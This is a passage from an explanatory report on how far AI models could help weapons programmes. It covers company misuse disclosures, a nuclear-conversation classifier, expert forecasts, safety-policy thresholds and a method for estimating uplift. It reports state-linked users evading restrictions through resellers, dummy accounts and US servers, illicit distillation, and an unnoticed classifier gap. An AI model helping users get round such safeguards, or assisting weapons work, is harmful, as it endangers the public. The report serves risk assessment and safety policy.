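Biologists use the same methods to understand a disease, defend against it and make it worse. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that all the diseases in the cases occur naturally and currently threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes also study infections to protect their troops. Koblentz said nobody could tell from the published information whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme.

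Some users tried to hide who they were by working through resellers, dummy accounts or servers in the United States, but this is also ambiguous. They may have been protecting a secret programme, or simply have wanted the same tools as scientists in countries that Anthropic serves. An unnamed expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with the innocent explanation.

Koblentz would look at the scientists' publications, institutions and funding, and any other evidence of an active weapons programme. Little of this appears in a conversation with Claude. Even the scientists may not know the real purpose of their work. Anthropic notes that most researchers in the Soviet biological programme did not.

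Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. The five published cases are good evidence that scientists connected to such states want leading American models enough to evade restrictions, but weak evidence that any state is using copies of a model to develop biological weapons. Anthropic says the cases do not show an imminent threat.

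### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have seen

Other companies also report that AI speeds up cyber attacks, but most of their reports describe less autonomy than Anthropic's notable cases. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) noted that attacks typically still had a "human-in-the-loop" and that autonomous agents were not running whole campaigns.

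By October Microsoft was reporting more automation in attacks. According to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, the company found in its annual security report that AI had cut some stages of an attack from days to minutes, that sophisticated attackers needed to intervene only a little, and that some were starting to move to fully autonomous attacks. Microsoft agreed with Anthropic that the methods were not new.

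Microsoft can observe victims as well as AI users, so its figures are a useful check. The share of incidents that began with an attack on a public-facing application rose from 15% to 24% in a year, and Microsoft thinks attackers' use of AI to find flaws is a likely reason. But a larger share does not prove there were more such attacks, because other kinds of incident may have declined. The figures also do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

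Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers had become more productive in the last quarter of 2025, including at writing malicious software. Its May edition described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use. Google also found an attacker with a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and believes AI helped develop the exploit. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the attacker planned to use it widely and that Google may have prevented this by finding it first. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* quotes a Fortune report that Google does not think the attacker used Google's own model, Gemini. If that is right, Google would have missed the case if it had looked only at its own customers' accounts.

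OpenAI's published cases provide less evidence about scarce technical experts. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), the company reported finding no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence campaigns. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers usually combine AI with older tools and sometimes use several models.

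One of OpenAI's later cases shows that operatives can still trick people into working for them. Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America, but Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material came from local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russia.

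### Cases the companies may have missed

Some misuse escapes detection even on a company's own service. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure of a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap affected the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Nobody has published an estimate of how much misuse companies miss, so the number of known cases cannot show how common misuse is.

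Open-weight models leave an even larger gap in the record, because a careful weapons programme would probably run one on its own chips once the models were good enough. The groups in company reports may be those that needed a better model than they could run themselves or were careless about secrecy.

The companies also decide what to publish and how to describe it. Anthropic calls its September cases "the most notable and novel" it had found, so they make typical attackers look more capable than they are. ABC News notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the cases. It has commercial reasons to show that its models are powerful and that it controls them well. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching and publishing the biology cases, but Gounder quotes his warning that these efforts were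 voluntary.

Another reason not to treat the cases in the September report as the limit of what attackers can do is that they mostly involved Anthropic's weaker models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models. It was illicit *distillation*, in which someone covertly collects a model's answers to train another model. The stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have worked. But Fable 5 came out only in June, so attackers had less than three months to misuse it before the reporting period ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which beat the Zero Energy range, came out after the period ended.

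## Nuclear weapons and the use of simulations and expert judgement

Hong and colleagues could test laboratory skill with a harmless virus, and AISI could test hacking on an imaginary company's network. Researchers have no such safe substitute for a public test of nuclear weapons design. Governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret, so an AI company's staff often can't tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is right, and a government can't publish the correct answers without revealing the secret.

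Weapons programmes also find it hard to check their work, because the only complete test of a design is a nuclear explosion. Few countries have ever set one off, and the organisation that runs an international network of sensors aims to detect at least 90% of explosions as powerful as 1,000 tonnes of TNT (Allison and Herzog, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025). The evidence on AI and nuclear weapons therefore comes from confidential tests, specialists' opinions, mathematical models and forecasts.

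### Tests behind closed doors

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading model in a top secret environment before. Anthropic later described a safeguard that came out of these tests, but did not say how much Claude could have helped a weapons programme.

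The safeguard is a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that secrecy rules allowed the company's staff to use. The NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the two tested the classifier on hundreds of invented conversations. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. By August 2025 Anthropic was running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

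The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that they are rare. The classifier labelled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly, which implies that roughly 73% of them were harmful. If there were 300 conversations in total (an invented figure), only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.7%. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless.

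Even an excellent classifier for nuclear questions also doesn't show whether the model's answers could replace a specialist. OpenAI examined the answers themselves in 2024, when nine experts in radiological and nuclear topics probed a helpful-only version of its o1 model. According to OpenAI's system card, this work used only unclassified information, so it could not show how the model would do on classified problems.

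American officials can now test more models in private. In May 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced agreements with AI developers that allow testing in classified environments. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from across the government can take part. The public learns little from these tests. An executive order of June 2026 set up a more formal classified system for measuring models' cyber skills. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under this system, the head of one agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

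### Why specialists worry more about material

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held a series of workshops for AI developers and nuclear security experts in 2025. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge. The Forum expects AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones.

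According to the Vienna Center's account in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but such a group might be able to build a crude device from public information if it had the material. Guards, barriers and computer security protect that material. The experts thought AI would help mostly with gathering information and planning a theft or sabotage, and less with carrying it out, because the best-protected sites would probably still require someone to get inside.

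Many copies of a model could share this kind of planning. Public documents about nuclear sites are too numerous and technical for most attackers to get through without software, and the copies could read them all. But some experts pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data, so they were unsure how much the newest models add.

The workshops provide only indirect evidence about weapons design. The organisers focused on the security of materials and facilities, partly because design is hard to discuss without classified information, so the participants did not test whether a model could do a designer's job. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, paid for the workshops, although Lackner and Kara describe their report as independent.

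Instead of stealing nuclear material, a state can try to make its own. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, interviewed 32 senior experts for Shaw, Williams and colleagues' *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025). Several feared that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make secret uranium enrichment easier. AI might make unwritten skills more accessible, identify dead ends in research, or help find new methods.

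One interviewee stressed that a bomb requires far less enrichment than a year's fuel for a large power reactor. A secret plant can therefore be much smaller than a commercial one. This makes the distinction between material and expertise less sharp than the workshops suggest, because AI labour that helped a state to enrich uranium would also ease its shortage of material.

The interviewees also emphasised how difficult it is to create and maintain a whole nuclear weapons enterprise. The report gives the range of their answers rather than a consensus, and it was not designed to study how AI might help weaker actors acquire weapons. Its passages on proliferation are informed opinions about what could happen, without estimates of how likely it is.

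### Which workers the copies could replace

The Federation of American Scientists held a discussion with more than 60 people from government, industry and research in February 2026. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants thought AI could automate parts of nuclear weapons research, especially where a lot of data already exists, such as simulations of explosions and of how warheads age. They also mentioned maintenance and logistics. The table applies the same reasoning to four kinds of labour in a weapons programme.

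| Work | What copies could do | What would still limit the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Write and run programs, and analyse the results | Data from real experiments, much of it secret |
| Engineering support | Check calculations, write software, suggest causes of faults | Making and measuring real parts |
| Procurement | Look for suppliers, write to them and track orders | Export controls, and sellers who may report a purchase |
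| Plant operation | Monitor instruments, predict breakdowns and advise staff | Equipment, people on site and running time |

Simulation is the easiest of these to hand over to AI, but only countries that have tested weapons can check their simulations against real measurements. Running more copies of the AI doesn't give a newcomer those measurements.

An established nuclear power can use AI labour at once. The NNSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all the agency's laboratories share. OpenAI staff with security clearances advise on safety, and OpenAI says the partnership includes "careful and selective review of use cases". Los Alamos already has experienced designers, so the models save them time. More AI labour might speed up an established power's work on new or existing warheads,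 but it would not increase the number of nuclear powers.

A group with neither material nor facilities is at the other extreme. If its chance of obtaining enough material is one in 1,000, its chance of building a weapon can be no higher, however much expertise it has, unless that expertise helps it get the material. In the Federation's report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that the Manhattan Project's scientists already knew that keeping any single secret would not stop the bomb from spreading. Inspectors have concentrated on uranium and plutonium ever since.

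Expert labour could make the most difference to a state between these extremes, with nuclear plants and trained engineers but nobody who has built a weapon. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to produce nuclear material but have not made weapons. Such a state might be short of only a few kinds of specialist.

This fits a pattern that Robert Wiblin and the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange discuss in 80,000 Hours' *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* (2026). Advice makes little difference to people who would succeed anyway or are certain to fail, so it helps people of middling ability most. What counts as middling depends on the task. Wiblin suggests that for the hardest projects, only a state may be close enough to success for AI to matter. But the roughly ten states have mostly not wanted to build a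 bomb, and AI labour can't make them want one, though it might make the project look cheaper and easier to hide.

### A race between hiding and detection

Allison and Herzog have built a mathematical model of states that try to make a weapon in secret. It gives one score, P, to all the technologies that help them, including AI, 3D printing and simulation software. Another score, D, covers the technologies that help other countries to find out, such as satellites and the analysis of trade records. The difference between them is the *Relative Advantage Index*, or RAI:

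RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here t is the number of years since 2025. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which means detection is well ahead. The units are arbitrary.

P follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. It grows by a nearly constant percentage each year at first, then levels off:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g depends on how fast AI improves. The ceiling of 120 represents material and physical limits that better software cannot remove. D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. In the ordinary case, D gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7.

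The chance of detecting a secret attempt depends on the gap between the scores:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 55%. It rises to 98% when detection leads by ten points and falls to 12% when the hiders lead by ten, with a minimum of 10%.

The model's next input is the *hazard*, the rate at which states make secret attempts. Allison and Herzog set it at 0.05 a year, or one attempt every 20 years on average. Multiplying the hazard by the chance of escaping detection and adding up the result over ten years gives the expected number of undetected attempts, R. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

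In a second version of the model, states become bolder when hiding looks easy:

hazard = 0.05 × (1 + 3 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40))))

By this formula, the hazard doubles when the hiders lead by about 33 points and approaches four times its starting value as their lead grows further.

Allison and Herzog ran both versions for three speeds of AI progress. They also ran a "moonshot" scenario, in which governments invest early in detection. This investment raises D by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes the detection curve steeper. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

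| Scenario | Assumed doubling time | Ordinary detection | Ordinary detection, bolder states | Moonshot | Moonshot, bolder states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 16% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 76% | 32% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection can contain the danger if AI improves slowly or moderately, but not if it improves very fast. If improvement is very fast, they favour controls on the technology, such as limits on access to model weights, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

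### What the assumptions decide

If states do not become bolder, the results depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D. The chance of detection then soon drops to almost 10%, so each further year adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, to R. In the Limited AI scenario, P overtakes D after 6.3 years, leaving 3.7 years of the decade, and 3.7 × 0.045 gives 0.17, the published value of R. The same calculation gives 0.25 for Disruptive AI and 0.40 for Transformative AI, compared with published values of 0.26 and 0.40.

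P was bound to overtake D eventually, because P can rise to 120, while ordinary detection never exceeds 59. The growth rate determines when this happens. The finding that faster AI means more secret bombs therefore follows from the model's assumptions.

Whether the moonshot succeeds depends on how many years the calculation covers. With Limited AI, improved detection leads P by only about two points after ten years, and P overtakes it about four months later. Over 15 years, with the same formulas and no further upgrades, the probability of an undetected attempt is about 32% with ordinary detection and 19% with the moonshot. The investment delays the risk by about four years, which governments could use to improve detection again, but doesn't remove it.

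Few of the inputs come from measurements of nuclear programmes:

- The hazard has the best support. Investigators uncovered four secret nuclear efforts between 1991 and 2024, and two of these began before 1991. The other two give a rate of 0.06 a year, close to the assumed 0.05. But this counts only the programmes that someone found.
- The steepness of the detection curve refers to a standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect about 90% of large diversions of material. That is a target and not a record of success. At the starting gap of −30, the formula gives a chance of more than 99.99%.
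- The growth rates come from other technologies. The 25-month doubling time matches the improvement of computer chips and the interval between two OpenAI models, and the seven-month one matches the growth of some AI abilities. Neither measures how much easier it has become to hide a nuclear programme.
- Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores, the ceiling, the 10% minimum and the effect on bolder states because they seemed plausible.

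They acknowledge this, writing that the index "is not intended as a predictive tool". In their sensitivity tests, varying the boldness of states over a plausible range more than doubled the risk. However, their article reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk when AI improves fastest, but the formula implies a cut of only about 6%.

The model also has no term for how many specialists a programme lacks or how many of them an AI could replace, which are what matter most to the argument about AI copies. Both are part of P, which Allison and Herzog assume will grow. The model also treats an attempt that escapes detection as a success. Iraq's programme largely escaped the inspectors until 1991 and still had no bomb, partly because it lacked skilled people.

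The scholar Montgomery argues that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier machinery. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is in general commercial use, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. Their reply is reasonable for office work, but Montgomery's objection still applies to plants and workshops, where staff have to turn advice into working equipment.

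Copies of an AI could also help detect weapons programmes. Intelligence agencies already use software to find suspicious purchases in trade records, and the copies could examine far more satellite images than human analysts can. In the model, detection improves only in occasional steps because Allison and Herzog expect official bodies to adopt new tools slowly. If those bodies adopted AI as quickly as those hiding programmes did, P might overtake D much later or not at all.

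### Asking panels for probabilities

A forecast makes expert judgement easier to check, because it replaces "possible" or "unlikely" with a number. The best-developed forecasts of catastrophe from AI concern biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters* (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

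The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

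The panel was much less successful at predicting AI progress. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied a risk of about 1.5% once AI reached that level.

A later panel gave a lower figure. In Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 forecasters, including 17 virologists, answered a similar question after o3 had passed the test, and their median was again 0.3%. The panels had different members, and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, when an imagined advance becomes real, people may raise their estimates less than they expected to, perhaps because a test score then looks less impressive.

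The second panel made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much AI would help novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters predicted 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. Knowing the subject did not make people's forecasts more accurate, although the groups were so small that chance could explain the difference.

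The two panels suggest that experts have underestimated how fast models improve on written tests and overestimated how much those scores mean for laboratory work. Nuclear specialists could easily make both mistakes, and they would be corrected less often because most of the test results are secret.

After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who replied again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. This fivefold difference in success rates raised their median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%, which suggests that they thought other obstacles would offset much of the benefit.

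The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the second panel's first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. They agreed more closely after they saw the results and one another's forecasts, but people who share their reasoning can converge on a wrong answer. The definition includes accidents, such as a leak from an ordinary laboratory, so not all of the risk they estimated comes from weapons.

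In his January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic that year higher, at 1–2%. He expected the risk to rise significantly as models improved, and thought researchers had focused too much on novices and too little on people with real training.

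## How the uplift to a whole programme could be estimated

Estimating the uplift to a whole weapons programme requires combining results from separate tasks with information about the programme's staff, schedule and physical work. AI companies' safety policies come closest to providing a standard for this. Each policy sets thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company plans stronger safeguards, and the company bases its tests largely on how those thresholds are worded.

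### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic has changed its weapons thresholds several times. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the October 2024 version had a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, covering models that could "meaningfully assist" someone with them. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic 2026). In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and limited the specific weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for novel weapons then covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing.

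The current CB-2 wording, under which a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' policy-tracker entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought its models might give such groups significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The February wording would probably have covered those models, so the change mattered in practice. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its biological safeguards to more kinds of use and to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon.

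The new wording is easier to test, because an assessor can ask whom the team would otherwise have needed to recruit. But it does not cover a model that makes many ordinary teams much faster without replacing any top experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think crossing it is harmless, since they will always find reasons to rewrite a rule that is about to delay a release.

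### Thresholds at other companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would give them. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without people once someone connects it to equipment. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was still using the framework's levels in September, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber attacks.

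The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that give actors with low to medium resources help with weapons, and so add to the expected harm on a severe scale.

None of these weapons thresholds includes a number of copies or a computing budget. OpenAI's High level for cyber attacks comes closest because it covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", but it gives no figure for the scale.

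The companies are much more exact about AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the Critical level includes progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as weapons development, but its detailed definition applies only to AI. A model meets that definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

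The cost condition indirectly limits the number of copies. At Epoch AI's upper rate of $100 an hour, five times a software engineer's pay is about $1 million a year. At Fable 5.2's prices, that would pay for roughly seven to 13 copies running continuously. A threshold for weapons work would need a different limit, because a secret programme might pay a hundred times the normal salary to replace a specialist it cannot hire.

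AI companies can define the threshold for AI research in units of labour and time because they have their own staff and records to compare with, but they have no such records for weapons programmes.

Rules for testing can also set a budget. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic told its staff to use 1% of compute to draw out a model's best performance. In the 2024 version, it instead required them to match the effort expected of an adversary. This is a better principle because a state may make far more attempts than a tester, but it lets the company decide the budget. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that some of its early tests had not included *best-of-N* (making several attempts and keeping the best), which is the simplest way to use many copies.

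### A method in seven steps

An assessor could estimate the uplift to a whole programme as follows. A *specialist-year* is the work of one specialist for one year.

1. Name the actor, with its money, staff and equipment, and work out the best it could do without AI.
2. Divide the programme into kinds of work and estimate the specialist-years that each needs.
3. For each kind, measure how much of the specialists' work the model can do to their standard.
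4. Repeat the measurements with different numbers of copies and different computing budgets.
5. Find the critical path, and estimate how much AI shortens each step on it.
6. Add the time that people spend checking and correcting the model's work.
7. Give each input a range and report the range of results.

The first step, choosing a baseline, has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose the programme's desk work would take 60 specialist-years with the tools of 2021, which OpenAI uses as its baseline, and 50 with the AI models of 2023, which Anthropic gives as an example of a baseline. If the work takes 12 with a new model, the saving is 48 specialist-years against the 2021 baseline and 38 against the 2023 one. If the actor could already reduce the work to 20 with an open-weight model, the new model saves only eight more. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the danger needs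 one of the larger figures, while a company deciding whether to release one more model might look at the smallest.

The third step, measuring replacement, means giving models and specialists the same work. Anthropic has an internal test of how well models could substitute for its own researchers. Mowshowitz reports scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. Such a score does not measure the share of a job that a model can take over, because all the other tasks may depend on the ones it fails. An assessor would have to weight the tasks by how long they take people, and list separately any that the programme cannot do without.

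In the fourth step, the assessor should do two sets of runs. In one, every copy gets a full budget, which shows what a rich state could achieve. In the other, the copies share a fixed total, which shows whether a poorer group should pay for more copies or for a few to work longer.

### An invented programme

Suppose a programme needs 100 specialist-years of work over five years, or an average of 20 specialists at a time. Sixty of those specialist-years are desk work. All figures in this example are invented.

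| Kind of work | Specialist-years | Share that AI replaces | Specialist-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and analysis | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Software and simulation | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Purchasing and records | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Choosing designs and interpreting results | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Laboratory, workshop and testing | 40 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 48% | 48 |

Suppose AI replaces 80% of the desk work and saves 48 specialist-years. The schedule would improve much less. If desk work takes two of the five years on the critical path, and building and testing take the other three, halving the duration of the desk work would shorten the programme to 3 + (2 × 0.5) = 4 years. Even if unlimited copies of the AI finished the desk work instantly, the programme would still take three years.

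Checking the AI's work reduces the saving in labour. If people need one hour to check work that would have taken them ten, checking takes 4.8 specialist-years and the net saving falls to 43.2. If they need two and a half hours, checking takes 12 specialist-years, and the programme may not have enough qualified people to do it. Two senior specialists working for four years supply eight specialist-years, which is enough for 4.8 years of checking but not for 12, and they also have other work to do.

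With the lighter checking, people still have to do 56.8 specialist-years of work, which takes about 14 specialists over four years. If the programme's leaders care more about secrecy than speed, they could keep to the original five years and use only 11 or 12.

This programme needs 48 specialist-years of work over four years, or 12 specialists at a time. Epoch AI's figures for software tasks imply that one copy does the work of between half a programmer and five programmers. If the same range applied to these specialists, three to 24 copies would be enough. At Fable 5.2's list price, 24 copies would cost about $2 million to $3.5 million a year. A thousand copies would be useful mainly for repeated attempts at the same hard problem.

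The example also shows the difference between Anthropic's two wordings. Saving 48 specialist-years would surely count as significant help. But people still have to spend seven specialist-years choosing designs and interpreting results. If only a world-leading specialist can do that work, and the programme cannot recruit one, the model has not functionally substituted for the scarce expert, and the programme may fail despite the labour saved.

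### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. The starting point is the case with lighter checking, which saves about 43 specialist-years and takes four years. It treats the three years of building and testing as three one-year rounds.

| Input | Range tried | Net specialist-years saved | Length of programme in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of desk work that AI replaces | 40% to 95% | 22 to 51 | 4 |
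| Checking, as a share of the work replaced | 50% to none | 24 to 48 | 4 |
| Years of desk work on the critical path | 1 to 4 | 43 | 4.5 to 3 |
| Cut in the duration of that desk work | 10% to 90% | 43 | 4.8 to 3.2 |
| Rounds of building and testing | 4 to 2 | 30 to 57 | 5 to 3 |

The number of rounds is the only input here that strongly affects both labour and time, because each round takes a year and about 13 specialist-years of hands-on work. If better design choices remove one round, the programme takes three years, the same as with unlimited copies and no better choices. If the model's confident mistakes add a round, the programme takes five years, as long as it would without AI. An assessor with a small budget should therefore start by testing how well a model picks designs that work.

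OpenAI has begun to test something close to this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test, Bio-Probe, in which a model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the experiment will support a given hypothesis. A team that can predict its results well can skip some experiments. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model could not have read the answers. Twenty-one results are too few for a precise estimate, but laboratories could easily supply more.

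The example assumes that AI saves no hands-on work, which may underestimate the saving. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. A single success does not show how many others tried and failed, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial gained little from AI on the hardest tasks. Still, the assessor should try a range of values for the saving. If AI guidance cut hands-on work by 20%, it would save another eight specialist-years and could shorten the programme from 4 years to 3.4.

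For the seventh step, an assessor might know only that AI replaces between 40% and 95% of the desk work and that checking takes up to half of the time replaced. The saving could then be anywhere from 12 to 57 specialist-years, though it reaches either extreme only if both inputs are at their limits. If every value in each range is equally likely and the inputs are unrelated, the saving falls between 17 and 48 specialist-years 90% of the time. But the inputs are probably related, because a model that does less of the work well also needs more checking, and this makes the 90% range wider.

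### Choosing what to measure

*Expert-days saved* is the easiest result to measure, since trials can time people with and without AI. At 220 working days a year, the invented programme saves about 9,500 expert-days. This measure counts every day equally, so it would rise if the model wrote more routine software but hardly change if the model supplied the one decision the project needed.

Measuring the *smallest team that succeeds* deals with that problem. If teams never succeed without a certain specialist, the smallest successful team must include that specialist, however much of the other work AI does. Team size is also relevant to secrecy. Finding the smallest team takes many trials, though, because a small team may succeed once by luck.

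*Calendar time* matters to governments and inspectors trying to discover a programme before it finishes. *Cost* matters less for a state. Even if each specialist cost $500,000 a year, 43 specialist-years would come to about $22 million, a small part of a budget of hundreds of millions. But for criminals who attack thousands of companies, cost may decide which attacks are worth making. One of OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track is that an actor could not achieve the outcome with older tools at the same scale or for the same cost.

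The *chance of success* is closest to what a government wants to know. It can stay the same however much labour AI saves, as in the example of the project with 20 decisions. It is hard to estimate because nobody can run a real programme a hundred times and count the successes.

*Worst achievable harm* can outweigh all the others, since a small increase in the chance of a pandemic may be worse than a large increase in the chance of a local attack. CB-2 and OpenAI's framework both already include a minimum level of harm. OpenAI's framework covers death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No safe experiment can measure the worst achievable harm, so specialists would have to assign each scenario to a broad class of severity.

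The most useful main result would be the chance that a team of a stated size succeeds by a stated deadline, because it combines three of these measures. Expert-days saved could serve as supporting evidence, and the class of harm could be reported separately.

### A harmless experiment

Researchers could measure this chance directly on a project with the structure of a weapons programme but no dangerous content. The project should need several specialties, several rounds of building and testing, and a result that a machine can measure. One suitable project is building a cheap sensor for lead in drinking water. It takes chemistry, electronics and software, and a laboratory can test the sensor on water samples the teams have never seen.

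The researchers would recruit science graduates with no experience of sensors and assign them at random to teams of one, three or six. Each team would get no AI, one copy of a leading model, ten copies or 100. With ten teams for each of the 12 combinations, this would need 120 teams and 400 people. Teams would spend two weeks on a design, which a laboratory would build and test, and then two more weeks improving it. Ten further teams would have a human sensor specialist and no AI, to measure how much expertise helps with this task. The researchers would set the standard for success in advance, and the laboratory would not know which team had sent which design.

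If people working alone with 100 copies succeeded about as often as teams of six without AI, the copies would have replaced five people on this task. If ten copies did as well as 100, the operator would gain nothing from the other 90. If extra copies helped large teams more than small ones, that would suggest that people's ability to check the work had become the bottleneck.

The experiment would be large but feasible. Pooling teams of different sizes, the researchers could compare 30 teams that have 100 copies each with 30 that have one. If the true success rates were 50% and 20%, they would find a statistically significant difference about 70% of the time. At Fable 5.2's list price, four weeks of tokens for all the teams would cost roughly $20 million to $37 million if the copies never paused. A developer testing its own model would pay much less, and could add a few teams with 1,000 copies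 to extend the curve.

Some parts of biology already have harmless substitutes of this kind. Turner also describes a simulated laboratory in which Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three benign organisms and plan tests of the results. A simulation is cheap enough to repeat with many different numbers of copies, though it cannot reveal problems that its makers did not include.

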